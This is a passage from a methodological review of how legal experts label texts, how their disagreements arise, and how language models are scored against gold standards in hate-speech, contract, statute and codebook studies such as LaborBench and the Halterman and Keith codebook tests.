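In other studies, law students sorted passages into categories. OPP-115 is a collection of 115 privacy policies from 2016, in which students marked what each passage disclosed about the use of personal data. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (Brackin, 2026) reports how far the students agreed and tests language models against their labels. In *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (Van Dijck, Aguilera and Chakravarthy, 2024), students marked definitions, exceptions, obligations, powers and other components of EU regulations after more than ten rounds of training.

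Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked the most abstract questions, in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*. Their coders read U.S. Supreme Court opinions and judged where each one fell on fourteen contrasts in legal philosophy, such as natural law versus legal positivism.

| Study | Coders | Texts | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zufall and colleagues | Public prosecutors | 156 invented posts | Kappa 0.79 |
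| Korre and colleagues | Two people trained in law, one in criminology | 100 tweets under three laws | Average kappa 0.19 to 0.43 |
| Xu and colleagues | Two human-rights specialists | 76 pairs of a case and an article | Kappa −0.03 to 0.56, average 0.24, for highlighted words |
| OPP-115, as reported by Brackin | Three law students | 115 privacy policies | Fleiss' kappa 0.49 to 0.91 by category, average 0.71 |
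| Van Dijck and colleagues | Eight third-year law students, two or three per task | 200 provisions | 0.25 to 0.91 by category, before revision |
| Zheng and colleagues | Three law-trained coders | 220 court opinions | Fleiss' kappa 0.47 |

Within a single study, agreement can depend more on the category being labelled than on who labels it. In the EU legislation, students agreed almost perfectly on what counts as a reference to another law (kappa 0.91) and fairly well on obligations (alpha 0.69). On powers, meaning the authority to impose duties or grant permissions, alpha was only 0.25. An average over all the categories would hide how unreliable the ground-truth labels for powers are.

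### Why experts disagree

Three coders in the study by Korre and colleagues disagreed about the tweet "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". Two thought that neither the wording nor the call for deportation necessarily showed a racial motive. The third judged the tweet prosecutable after considering its timing, the political climate and the implied reference to the wall on the US–Mexico border. A disagreement like this could have at least five causes.

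**Missing facts.** It is unclear who "them" refers to in the tweet, and the coders had no replies or earlier posts to consult. All three laws depended mainly on whether a post incites violence, which the coders found hard to judge from a single tweet. The students who labelled EU legislation had a similar problem because they saw only one provision at a time. When a provision let traders keep selling existing stocks, the students couldn't check whether it was an exception to a general ban in another provision.

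The human-rights study offers a rough test of this cause. The Court's database often leaves out an applicant's secondary complaints. The specialists' kappa averaged 0.09 for the articles it had left out and 0.28 for the others. Agreement was also lower on Article 6, the right to a fair trial, which has many parts that the task did not distinguish (0.15 against 0.26). Xu and colleagues conclude that missing information about the complaint was the main source of disagreement. The evidence is indirect, though, because the facts of a case may contain little that bears on a secondary complaint.

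Some disagreements come from unclear guidelines. The three coders may have agreed entirely about the law and about American politics, but nobody had told them whether to take political background into account. Korre and colleagues conclude that guidelines should specify this. In the EU study, one student counted technical standards, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization, as "law" and another did not. Adding a sentence to the codebook would settle this kind of dispute.

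Coders with the same facts and the same instructions can still set different thresholds for applying a definition. Ludwig and colleagues note that Germany's Federal Court of Justice requires incitement to hatred to go "beyond mere rejection and contempt". Two lawyers could both accept that test and still disagree about whether "Deport them all" meets it.

Some disputes are about what the law covers. Suppose a statement calls for deporting "them", meaning migrants in general. According to Zufall and colleagues, the EU's minimum standard does not protect "foreigners" or "refugees" without further specification, whereas German law also protects "sections of the population", which can include refugees. Their guidelines also count violent expulsion as violence, so people could disagree about whether a call for deportation by lawful means qualifies. The students labelling EU legislation disagreed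 about whether provisions saying that member states "shall establish" a legal framework impose an obligation or grant a power.

Xu and colleagues expected rival readings to lower agreement between specialists in cases where the Court's judges had split, but agreement was higher in those cases (kappa 0.34) than in unanimous ones (0.22). They attribute this to later case law, which they say had settled the questions by the time the specialists read the cases, but they did not test this explanation. They also report that the two specialists highlighted more of the same words when they predicted different outcomes (0.34 against 0.23). However, the paper describes the opposite coding for that variable, so the higher figure may belong to specialists who predicted the same outcome.

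Coders may disagree because one of them made a mistake, such as overlooking a hashtag or forgetting an instruction. Van Dijck and colleagues tried to filter out these mistakes by telling the students where they disagreed with someone, without saying who had chosen what, and letting them reconsider. Agreement (alpha) on prohibitions rose from 0.49 to 0.71, which suggests that many of those disagreements were mistakes. Agreement on powers rose only from 0.25 to 0.35, and on rights it fell from 0.50 to 0.46, so the students had apparently meant what they marked in those categories.

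The students also labelled 20 of the provisions a second time. One student's second set of conditional ("if-then") statements matched the first set with a kappa of −0.08, although that student had matched two colleagues at 0.71 and 0.79 in the main round. Van Dijck and colleagues infer that the students saw more than one justified answer. This can't fully explain the result, because students who chose freely among justified answers would match their colleagues no better than they matched themselves. Fatigue or the small sample probably contributed.

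A researcher can find out why coders disagree by changing one thing at a time and asking them again, since the label alone doesn't show the cause. If the coders of the deportation tweet agree once they learn who "them" refers to, they disagreed because they lacked a fact. If they agree once they are told to ignore politics, the guidelines were at fault. If they still disagree after both changes, they probably differ about the law or the threshold, and further training is unlikely to help much.

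### One right answer or several?

*I beg to differ* (Braun, 2023) reviewed how the makers of legal datasets for machine learning handle disagreement between coders, and found that every dataset analysed had removed all traces of it. The accompanying papers often give little detail on how the coders' first labels were turned into the gold standard. The review covered 29 publications, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.76 and an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68, according to a summary by van Dijck and colleagues. These averages may overstate agreement, because many studies do not report it at all.

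Removing disagreement makes sense if it is noise around a right answer. The German prosecutors are the best evidence that it is, because they had the same professional training, worked from the same statute and mostly reached the same verdicts. The rise in agreement on prohibitions also fits this view. The labels for powers fit it much less well, because the students still disagreed widely after more than ten rounds of training and a chance to reconsider.

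Korre and colleagues take the opposite view. They follow Valerio Basile, who has argued that on highly subjective tasks all the experts may be correct and that a gold standard should give their opinions equal weight. This preserves minority readings that a majority vote would erase, but it also preserves errors. A coder who forgot that the Italian law leaves out gender would be making a mistake rather than offering another legitimate reading, but a dataset that weighs every label equally would treat both the same way.

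A third approach, which legal systems use, is to authorise someone to settle the question. Before the English appeal court ruled on the chicken coop in 1951, a lawyer could reasonably have argued that it was or wasn't a vehicle. After the ruling, it was a vehicle for the purposes of that Act, even if other lawyers disagreed. On this view, a label can be defensible on one date and wrong on the next, so a gold standard needs to specify a date and a jurisdiction.

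Courts will never rule on most of the tweets in a dataset, so researchers have to predict whether a court would find them prosecutable, and the experts making those predictions disagree. Even the prosecutors, who hold official positions, did not agree perfectly (their kappa was below 1).

Researchers can apply each of these views to different questions in the same dataset. Zheng and colleagues had a law professor resolve disagreements about how each Supreme Court opinion answered the main legal question, because the opinion itself settles that. They kept all three coders' labels for the questions about legal philosophy.

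### The argument against forcing a verdict

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) objects to "ambiguity collapse", in which a language model picks one of a word's several legitimate readings and so bypasses the human process of arguing about the meaning. The term covers words with several distinct senses, such as "harmful", which can refer to physical or emotional harm, and words with one sense but an unclear boundary, such as "tall".

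Gur-Arieh and colleagues take their legal example from *Snell*, an American insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom put the question to ChatGPT, which answered that it can be considered landscaping and explained why. Other prompts produced the opposite answer. A judge would normally compare the possible readings, weigh policy considerations and publish reasons that others can criticise or appeal. Gur-Arieh and colleagues question whether the dispute had a single correct answer for a model to find, whereas critics of such experiments usually ask whether the model is reliable.

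People and institutions also settle ambiguous questions all the time, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons to treat models differently. First, models are cheap and always available, so any tendency in how they read a word affects an enormous number of cases. Second, people may be more inclined to treat a model's polished output as final than another person's opinion. Third, when a court or a medical body settles a meaning, it follows a procedure and gives attributed reasons that others can contest.

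Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment by He and colleagues, in which a panel of models applied the written principles that Anthropic uses to train its models. The panel disagreed about what counts as humanity's benefit in 85% of the scenarios. He and colleagues treat this as a fault and propose tightening the principles or the way models interpret them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think the disagreement shows that the principle leaves a moral choice open. They add that unanimity might have been more worrying, because the choice would then have gone unnoticed. If they are right, high agreement between models on an open-textured rule is not evidence that the rule is clear.

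Institutions, however, have to decide. A platform either removes the deportation tweet or leaves it up, and a prosecutor either opens an investigation or doesn't. A court cannot tell both parties to an insurance dispute that they are right. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose one reading to be useful, and they object only where the choice causes one of the harms they describe. They also point out that courts can limit how much a decision settles by ruling narrowly on the facts before them or declining to hear a dispute that is not yet ready for decision.

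Their argument is therefore stronger against hiding that a case was close than against giving a verdict. It is also stronger for courts than for content moderation, where human reviewers do not publish reasons for each decision either. A model that recorded its reading of the policy and allowed appeals could give users more to contest than they have now.

### Scoring a model when experts disagree

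A test that keeps every expert's label can score a model against those labels in several ways, which can give quite different results. Suppose three lawyers apply the toy threat rule to three posts. All three call the back-door post a threat, and none of them calls the exam post one. The third post reads "I'll break the legs of whoever keeps parking in my space", and two of the lawyers find its target identifiable enough for a threat. A model flags only the back-door post.

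| Scoring method | This model | Best possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match with the majority label | 67% | 100% |
| Average match with each lawyer | 78% | 89% |
| Match with any label in the acceptable set | 100% | 100% |
| Match on unanimous posts only | 100% | 100% |

When experts disagree, a model can't match all of them, so its score against individual experts can't reach 100%. In the study of Supreme Court opinions, pairs of coders gave the same label 69% of the time, and Zheng and colleagues found that the best models agreed with the coders about as often. A model could have scored higher by always giving the coders' most common label, which would have matched individual coders between 79% and 85% of the time, depending on how often all three coders differed.

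Another approach uses the distribution of labels as the target. Korre and colleagues converted the number of "prosecutable" votes into a four-step scale (not, unlikely, likely and definitely prosecutable) and scored each model by how many steps off its answer was. The deportation tweet received one vote, which makes it "unlikely prosecutable". A model that called it definitely prosecutable would be off by two steps, and one that called it not prosecutable would be off by one.

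This gives partial credit for near misses, but three votes are a rough measure. If one of the three experts finds a tweet prosecutable, the share of all such experts who would agree could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 91%. The names of the steps are also misleading because they suggest a probability of prosecution, while the votes show only how many coders thought the law applied.

A test can also accept a set of answers for each text, so that both verdicts on the parking post would count as correct. One way to choose the set is to include every label that any expert gave. This is simple, but one expert's mistake can make a wrong answer acceptable. It also relies on forced choices. A lawyer who finds both verdicts defensible still has to pick one, so three lawyers can give the same label even when the question is open, and lawyers can also split when each is certain. Asking each lawyer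 to list every verdict that a competent colleague could defend would avoid this problem, but it would take more of their time.

When there are only two possible verdicts, accepting both for a disputed text means that any answer counts as correct. Under Greek law, Korre and colleagues' coders split on 48 of the 100 tweets and unanimously judged another 48 not prosecutable. A program that always answered "not prosecutable" would therefore score 96% if either verdict were accepted on the disputed tweets. On the unanimous tweets alone, it would score 92% while missing every prosecutable one. Reports of such scores should also include precision, recall and the number of texts for which any answer was accepted.

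When a case was unclear, the coders of Supreme Court opinions could choose "Unknown/Hard to Say", and so could the models. In one version of the scoring, Zheng and colleagues treat that answer as correct wherever the three coders were not unanimous. They also separate three kinds of error: choosing the opposite side from a coder, abstaining where the coder took a side, and taking a side where the coder abstained. The distinction matters because a moderation system can pass an abstention to a person but may act on a wrong verdict at once. Testers should report how often a model abstains, since a model can reach high accuracy by answering only the easy cases.

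Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a related system that has the model judge each case under several paraphrases of the same policy, rather than asking it whether it is unsure. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the case to the people who write the policy. This catches some borderline cases, but the verdicts may also differ because the model is weak at the task, or agree on a case that divides lawyers. Only a comparison with lawyers' verdicts would show how often the model's verdicts differ on the cases that divide lawyers.

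The simplest way to account for disagreement among annotators is to report separate scores for unanimous and disputed texts. Brackin ran a language-model prompt on all 3,726 passages of OPP-115 and compared the results with the students' majority labels. Accuracy was 81.3% where the three students had agreed and 57.7% where they had not. The second figure is better than it looks, because at most two of the three students gave the majority label on a disputed passage, so a student picked at random would have matched it no more than 67% of the time.

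Brackin takes the drop as a sign that the method does worse on passages that people also find hard, and that it has no systematic bias. The first inference is reasonable, but the second doesn't follow, because a biased model could also do worse on disputed passages. The errors on the unanimous passages are more worrying, because a different reading of the text is least likely to justify the model's label there. On nearly one in five of these passages, the model departed from a label that all three students had chosen independently.

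## How is a gold standard built, and what if it is wrong?

When a model's answer differs from a label that every coder chose, the error is usually the model's, but sometimes the label is wrong. The people who made the gold standard may have misread the rule, overlooked a passage or copied the model's answer. A careful procedure prevents many of these errors, but not all. Government attorneys spent months compiling one set of answers that turned out to have more than a hundred gaps.

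### Drawing the sample and writing the guidelines

The first step is to choose the texts. Random sampling stops researchers from picking texts that suit the model, but it finds few examples of anything rare. If 1% of posts are threats, 500 random posts will contain about five. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026) describes a dataset of 529 passages from reviews of scientific papers, only 17 of which were biased in favour of the language a paper studied. Missing one of those 17 lowers a model's recall by about six percentage points.

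Researchers therefore often take a fixed number of texts from each category. Two experts checked *LAMUS* (2026), a collection of sentences from U.S. court opinions that a language model had sorted into six categories, by labelling 100 sentences from each category. Sampling this way makes rare categories measurable, but it changes the base rate. A model that labels 95% of threats and 95% of other posts correctly has a precision of 95% on a sample that is half threats, but only 16% on a platform where 1% of posts are threats. Testers have to reweight the results to match the real base rate before they report precision or F1.

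Testers also need to search deliberately for borderline texts. *A Novel Dataset for Classifying German Hate Speech Comments with Criminal Relevance* (Kums, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) gives pairs of comments that look alike but differ in law. "Foreigners out" is generally lawful in Germany, while a call to shoot all Muslims is incitement. With both in the sample, a tester can see whether a model reacts to the call for violence or merely to hostility towards a group. The team found some of its other comments by searching the platform X for banned slogans. Keyword searches find rare offences with little effort, but they miss every offence that avoids the keywords, so a model that relies on the same words will look better than it is.

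The next step is to write guidelines and try them on a small batch of texts, which reveals wording that coders read differently. The coders who labeled the scientific reviews began with a one-sentence definition of bias and used the first round to find edge cases. They ended up with four labels, including "needs context". They then rechecked their earlier labels so that the whole dataset followed the same version of the rule. The final test should exclude the pilot texts, because the researchers wrote the guidelines around them.

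### Choosing the coders

For the German dataset, six public prosecutors from a central office for internet crime, who handle reported hate comments every day, labelled 351 comments. Prosecutors' time is scarce, so the team held a workshop with them, turned the discussion into guidelines, and had two groups of three students and academic staff label another 839 comments.

| Coders | Comments | Banned propaganda | Incitement and threats | Insult and defamation | No offence | Agreement before discussion |
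| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six prosecutors | 351 | 47 | 68 | 89 | 158 | Reported as unanimous |
| First trained group | 416 | 16 | 121 | 119 | 214 | Fleiss' kappa 0.61 |
| Second trained group | 423 | 125 | 26 | 13 | 276 | Fleiss' kappa 0.81 |

Some comments fall into more than one class, so the classes add up to more than the number of comments.

The second group may have agreed more just because its material was easier. Most of its criminal comments contained banned propaganda, and some of that, such as the Hitler salute, is always an offence. The first group dealt mainly with incitement and insults, where it is harder to tell a crime from an opinion.

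The prosecutors' unanimity is impressive, but Kums and colleagues do not say whether each prosecutor labelled every comment alone. Prosecutors in one office also share habits that a court might not follow. The dataset also cannot show how closely the trained students' labels match the prosecutors', because the two groups never labelled the same comments. An overlap of even 100 comments would have allowed that comparison.

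Using students also made the labels coarser. People without professional expertise struggle to tell related offences apart, so the team merged them into three broad classes. Insult and malicious gossip, for example, are separate offences in the criminal code but share a class. A model can therefore score perfectly on this dataset without being able to distinguish those two offences.

Still, legal guidance seems to have made a large difference. Most of the comments came from older datasets whose coders had no legal background. The team chose only 300 comments as having no apparent criminal relevance, but the new coders labelled 648 of the 1,190 "no offence". They therefore found no offence in at least 348 comments that the team had collected or generated as probably criminal. Kums and colleagues suggest that the older coders' lack of expertise and the difficulty of the task both contributed.

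A general legal education may help less than daily practice with the rule in question. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a clause in each of three real contracts and asked people to choose from four options how it would settle a dispute. The 465 lay readers were right 55% of the time, and the 48 lawyers and judges, who had a median of 18.5 years in practice, were right about 59% of the time. The 77 law students did slightly better than the lay readers. None of these differences was statistically significant. On a contract for plastic bottles, the lawyers did worse than the lay readers because many of them assumed the usual commercial arrangement, which these parties had not adopted.

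Crowdworkers are the cheapest source of labels, and they may be the right source when a rule depends on how an ordinary reader would take a message. They agree less on complex codebooks. They may also use language models to do the work. *Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 33% to 46% of crowdworkers do so, so a researcher who compares a model with crowdworkers may partly be comparing it with another model.

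### Labelling, adjudicating and holding back a test set

Coders should label the texts independently, without seeing each other's labels or the model's, so that one mistake does not spread. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested what happens when coders do see a model's labels. Crowdworkers labelled 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about vaccination and community needs, with five people per excerpt. A label counted if at least three of the five chose it. Some workers saw labels suggested by GPT-4, while others saw no suggestions.

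GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 when scored against workers who had seen no suggestions, and its F1 rose to 0.79 when scored against workers who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same in both cases, so the whole gain came from workers adopting them. Telling the workers that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this. The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude from the conversations. For example, the label for people who based their vaccine decision on data applied to 4 excerpts without suggestions and 19 with them.

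Agreement statistics can't detect this problem, because coders who all follow the same suggestion will agree with one another. The crowdworkers in Schroeder and colleagues' study also felt more confident with suggestions, although they were no faster. Experts applying a detailed legal rule might resist suggestions better, but the study didn't test them. Smywiński-Pohl and colleagues describe a legal project in which suggestions did speed up the labelling of court opinions about drug searches during traffic stops. Saving time may justify using suggestions to label training data, but it doesn't justify using them to label a test of the model that made them.

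Researchers can still use a model to catch mistakes if the coders commit to their own labels first. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a sentence reveals about its speaker, coders saw the model's output only after their first judgement. An expert then reviewed the texts on which the labels disagreed. The coders had rarely applied a label wrongly (precision was above 0.9 for eight of nine categories), but they had missed many cases where one belonged (recall was often only about 0.5). For example, they overlooked that "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggests a vegetarian speaker. The recall figure probably exaggerates the problem, since it comes from the disputed texts.

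Researchers should measure agreement before the coders discuss their labels, because discussion hides how unclear the guidelines were. The two experts who checked the *LAMUS* sentences had a kappa of 0.85, which suggests that the six categories were clear to them. A separate comparison between the model's labels and theirs is needed to show whether the model sorted the sentences correctly.

Someone then has to adjudicate the remaining disagreements. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two assistants labelled the arguments in 50 texts, and the first author could choose only between the labels they had proposed. This rule limits the author's influence, but it also keeps a correct answer out of the gold standard if both assistants missed it. The rule also works poorly when coders rarely agree. The assistants counted the same number of arguments in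 only one of the 50 texts, so the author chose nearly every reference count. A later review of some texts where the model and the gold standard differed found that both labels were reasonable in most cases. An adjudicator should be able to record that both labels are reasonable, and to give a reason for each decision.

Some teams delete the hard cases. Kums and colleagues left out comments on which the students still disagreed after discussion. *LegalBench-BR* (2026), a test based on Brazilian court decisions, used Claude 3.5 Haiku to assign the reference labels and discarded the 573 of 3,678 records that the model marked as low-confidence. Another 196 labels were corrected with rules based on details in the court records, such as the chamber that heard the case. Deleting hard cases raises the scores of all models. Using one model's labels as the reference also rewards any other model that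 makes the same mistakes.

The last step is to hold back a test set that nobody uses to write prompts, choose examples or train the model. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), a study of UK employment tribunals, trained models on 32,030 machine-made labels but scored them on 1,128 claims that a human expert had labelled. Near copies must be kept together, either all in the test set or all outside it. In the German dataset, GPT-3.5 wrote 125 of the comments as variations on real ones. When Kums and colleagues tested a model, they showed it the most similar training comments as examples, and a variation on the same original could have revealed the answer.

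Holding back texts achieves little if the model has already seen them in training. About four-fifths of the German comments come from two older research datasets, so a model may have been trained on them, possibly with labels that the new coders rejected. Testing on texts that are newer than the model's training data offers some protection. In a second experiment, Arbel and Hoffman used 119 recent contracts, 112 of them filed after two of their models had finished training. The two models were right on 91% and 88% of those 112, the same as their overall rates, so memorization is unlikely to explain the results.

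### The provisions that the attorneys missed

Even careful lawyers can leave errors in a gold standard. Each year, attorneys at the U.S. Department of Labor spend more than six months comparing the states' unemployment-insurance laws. Stanford researchers turned the resulting tables into LaborBench, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether a given state has a given rule. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) used 1,647 of these questions to test three systems, including the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA).

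*What Is the Law?*, by Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, describes STARA, which splits a legal code into short provisions and attaches the definitions, headings and cross-references needed to understand each one. A keyword filter narrows the search, and a language model then applies written criteria to every remaining provision. Earlier tests of STARA showed that expert lists of laws can be incomplete. It found 514 federal criminal statutes missing from the fullest previous survey, an increase of 35%.

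STARA scored 83% against the attorneys' answers, compared with 64% for Lexis+ AI and 58% for Westlaw AI, two commercial products. STARA had answered "yes" 181 times where the attorneys' tables had no such rule. Because it cites the provision behind each "yes", Afane and colleagues could look up all 181. They found that 135 were correct and the attorneys had missed the provision. Another 44 were reasoning errors, and in the other two STARA had cited the wrong state's law. Counting those 135 as correct adds about eight points, and Afane and colleagues put STARA's corrected accuracy at 92%.

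One question was which states have a self-employment assistance programme or a law authorising one. These programmes let unemployed people keep their benefits while they start a business. The attorneys listed ten states. STARA found nine of them and added five more, which initially counted as errors. Maryland and Vermont turned out to have active programmes, and California and Washington had laws authorising one. Minnesota had CLIMB, a programme that lets people draw benefits while they train as entrepreneurs.

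| STARA on self-employment assistance | Against the attorneys' list | After the recheck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct "yes" answers | 9 | 14 |
| Wrong "yes" answers | 5 | 0 |
| States missed | 1 | 1 |
| Precision | 64% | 100% |
| Recall | 90% | 93% |

Four of the five additions are clear omissions by the attorneys. The fifth, Minnesota, is more debatable, because Afane and colleagues counted CLIMB as "functionally equivalent" to a self-employment programme. An attorney who left it out may have been using a narrower definition.

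The recheck also found mistakes by STARA. Another question was whether states may deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits. STARA correctly included West Virginia, which the attorneys had missed, but wrongly included Michigan, where the law only lets agencies share information about food stamps.

Many of the 44 reasoning errors involved rules that were still printed in the code but had expired. Michigan's code, for instance, contains a formula that applies only to benefit years that began before October 2000. The questions did not specify whether such rules counted. Similarly, some of STARA's apparent misses arose because the attorneys' tables included regulations, while STARA searched only statutes. Clearer guidelines on what the questions covered would have prevented these differences.

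### Was the correction fair?

The evidence that the attorneys missed many provisions is strong, because anyone can look up the statutes. The 92% figure is less reliable, because Afane and colleagues reviewed only the answers on which STARA and the attorneys differed. That kind of review can raise a system's score but not lower it, since an answer still counted as correct if both had wrongly said "no".

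The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many provisions both STARA and the attorneys missed. STARA correctly found about 700 provisions, of which the attorneys had missed 135, or 19%. STARA also missed 69 that the attorneys had found. If the attorneys also missed 19% of the provisions that STARA missed, then both missed about 16 more. Counting these would lower STARA's accuracy by one point.

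The true number may well be higher, because the attorneys and STARA probably tended to miss the same provisions. Afane and colleagues suggest that unusual wording hid some provisions from the attorneys, and they also blame it for provisions that STARA's keyword filter removed. Both could easily have missed a common rule that a state words unusually.

The comparison with the commercial systems has a different flaw. Only STARA's score was corrected, so its 92% is not directly comparable with the others' uncorrected 64% and 58%. Afane and colleagues checked the other systems' apparent false alarms on only three questions. The reported provision existed in 3 of 8 cases for Lexis+ AI and 5 of 47 for Westlaw AI, compared with 7 of 9 for STARA. They lacked the resources to review the rest, as Westlaw AI alone had 596.

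A corrected answer key would not necessarily help the other systems. On self-employment assistance, Lexis+ AI had found two of the five missing states. The correction would make those two answers correct, but three "no" answers that had counted as correct would become misses. Applying all 135 corrections to every system would raise Lexis+ AI to 68% at most and Westlaw AI to 66%. STARA's lead therefore looks real, even though its corrected score is not comparable with theirs. Part of the lead may come from the test conditions, since Westlaw AI limits questions to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut the explanations that the other systems received.

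A fairer recheck would include answers on which everyone agreed:

1. Write down in advance whether expired rules, regulations and equivalent programmes count.
2. Collect the answers on which any system disagrees with the key, or a random sample if there are too many. Add a random sample of the answers on which they all agree, both "yes" and "no".
3. Give the questions to lawyers who did not build any of the systems, and do not tell them who gave which answer. Some of the researchers who reviewed STARA's answers had helped to develop it.
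4. Have the lawyers search the law afresh for each "no", because there is no cited provision to check.
5. Estimate the error rate in each group, and score every system against the same corrected key.

STARA and the attorneys both answered "no" to about 800 questions. If lawyers rechecked a random 200 of these and found four errors, that would suggest about 16 errors in the whole group. If they found none, there could still be up to about 12. Rechecking is slow, but the sample can be much smaller than the original survey.

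### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can avoid relying on expert opinion if they already know the answer. Arbel and Hoffman hid a clause from each contract, so they knew what the parties had agreed. In a contract between a booking agency and a rapper, the hidden clause entitled the agency to its commission even if the show did not take place, unless the agency had been grossly negligent. Readers saw the rest of the contract and a dispute in which the rapper cancelled after an injury, and had to decide whether the agency would still be paid. Six language models answered such questions correctly 88% of the time, far more often than lawyers did.

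This shows that a model can predict what the parties wrote, but not that it got the answer from the contract. When the models saw only the contract's title and the question, they were still right 68% of the time. On two of the three contracts, removing the text did not lower their accuracy. The models evidently knew what such deals usually contain, which is a surface cue when the question is what these parties agreed. On the 119 recent contracts, they were right about 94% of the time when the hidden clause was conventional and about 60% when it reversed the usual default. Sixty percent is still far above the 25% expected by chance, so they were probably using the text to some extent.

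Even when researchers know the clause the parties wrote, they have to interpret it to some extent before using it as an answer key. The clause in the bottle contract let the manufacturer charge for stock it held because of the buyer's forecast, and also mentioned stock held for more than three months. For an invented dispute, Arbel and Hoffman marked "yes, because the buyer gave a projection" as correct and "yes, because the bottles have been held for an extended period" as wrong. They explain their choice but admit that the second answer is tempting.

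The method is also little help with disputes in which the parties disagreed or deliberately left a point open, as Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge. It is even harder to use for a criminal statute or a content policy. Hiding a clause of Meta's policy on threats would test a model's ability to guess the clause rather than to apply it to a post.

The nearest equivalent for statutes is to hide the outcome of a decided case and have the model predict it. In the study of employment tribunals, the expert who made the reference labels read the full judgments, while the models saw less. The researchers also tested human experts who had the same information as the models, which shows how well experts could predict the outcome from it. The outcome is a fact, but matching it shows only that a model predicted the tribunal's decision, which an appeal court might find was wrong.

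### Validating labels without a benchmark

Hansen, an economist at the Federal Reserve, proposes a test that needs no reference labels. A model labels a text, then writes many new texts that fit the label, on a similar subject and in a similar style. If the label captures the original, the new texts should resemble the original. A separate program measures the resemblance by turning each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. The label fails if at least 95% of comparable generated texts resemble the new texts more closely than the original does.

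The result counts only if the model passes two other checks. When it labels texts it generated itself, it must return the intended label at least 90% of the time. The texts it generates for different labels must also differ clearly from one another.

The second check shows when categories are too fine. Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed both checks when it sorted five financial texts into positive, neutral and negative. When it could also choose "mostly positive" and "mostly negative", it classed two of the texts as mostly negative. But when it wrote new texts meant to be mostly negative, it gave them that label only 5% to 7% of the time. A researcher could therefore find out, without hiring coders, that the model does not use the category consistently.

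Hansen also compared the test with human labels on sentences from financial news. Where the human coders all agreed, the model matched them on 92% of sentences, but only 82% of its labels passed the test, so the test rejected some labels that every coder supported. Where the coders often disagreed, the model matched the human label 65% of the time, and 68% of its labels passed. Some of the labels that passed contradicted the human ones, and Hansen argues that these reflected implications for share prices that people missed. That is possible, but the test cannot settle it because the same model produced both the labels and the generated texts.

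This is a serious limitation for legal and policy rules. Suppose a model treats any post with violent language as a threat. It labels the police post a threat, although the toy rule excludes it. When asked to write threats on the same subject, it writes posts with violent language and labels those as threats too. Its examples of harmless posts contain no violent language, so the two groups are clearly different and the wrong label could pass every check.

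Hansen acknowledges that the test misses errors in labelling and writing that cancel each other out, but considers them very unlikely because they would have to match in both directions. That seems too optimistic when the same model does the labelling and the writing, since a single mistaken idea of the category would produce matching errors. Measuring resemblance may not help either, because a post that makes a threat and a post that reports one can use nearly the same words. Hansen tested the method only on economic and financial texts, and notes that a model might refuse to write hate speech even if it can recognise it. For a content policy, the method can indicate that a model's categories are unstable, but someone still has to compare the labels with the rule.

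## Does the model use the definition it is given?

Comparing a model's labels with a gold standard can show that they are right, but not that the model used the definition in the prompt. A category's name and definition usually lead to the same label, so a model that relies on the name alone can still score well. To test for this, researchers pair the definitions with different names and check whether the model's labels change to match the definitions.

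Suppose a codebook defines a rally as a gathering that stays in one place and a march as a gathering that moves along a route. A news story describes 300 nurses who stood outside city hall for an hour and listened to speeches. A researcher swaps the two definitions, so that "march" now means a gathering that stays in one place, and asks the model to label the story again.

| Codebook | Label from a model that applies the definitions | Label from a model that relies on the names |
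| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Rally | Rally |
| Definitions exchanged | March | Rally |

Definition adherence is the share of the model's labels that match the moved definitions. A single text is weak evidence, because a model that relies on category names might mistake the nurses' gathering for a march, and the researcher would count that mistake as adherence. In a codebook with many categories, a mistake is less likely to match the label the moved definition requires.

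### Seven tests for a codebook

Halterman and Keith include this swap in a longer procedure for researchers coding texts with a language model. The researchers write the codebook in a standard format and run some tests that need no reference labels. They then score the model on a small labelled set, study its errors, and train it on labelled examples if it is still not good enough. Seven of the procedure's tests check how the model responds to the codebook.

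| Test | What the researcher does | Needs reference labels? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal labels | Checks that the model returns only labels from the codebook | No |
| Definition recovery | Shows the model a definition copied from the codebook and asks for its label | No |
| Codebook examples | Shows the model the codebook's own examples and asks for their labels | No |
| Order | Reverses or shuffles the entries and checks that the labels stay the same | No |
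| Exclusion | Adds an arbitrary exclusion to the codebook and a matching phrase to the text | Yes |
| Generic labels | Replaces the names with neutral ones, such as LABEL_1 | Yes |
| Swapped labels | Moves the definitions to different names | Yes |

For the exclusion test, the researcher adds a note to the codebook that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and adds "And we also support elephants" to the document. The model should reject the category only when both additions are present. To pass, it must answer correctly with both additions, with each one alone, and with neither.

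Halterman and Keith ran the tests on BFRS, a dataset of reports on political violence in Pakistan. Two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, did well on the first three tests, but their labels changed with the order of the entries. Both did poorly on the exclusion test and lost accuracy with generic or swapped names. So they could find a definition in the prompt but did not reliably apply it to a new text.

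The models' written answers also suggest that they don't always use the definitions they are given. Mistral-7B labelled one news story a rally, a word that appeared in its first sentence, although the story clearly fitted the codebook's definition of a demonstration. It also labelled a call for more education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook explicitly excludes education from that category.

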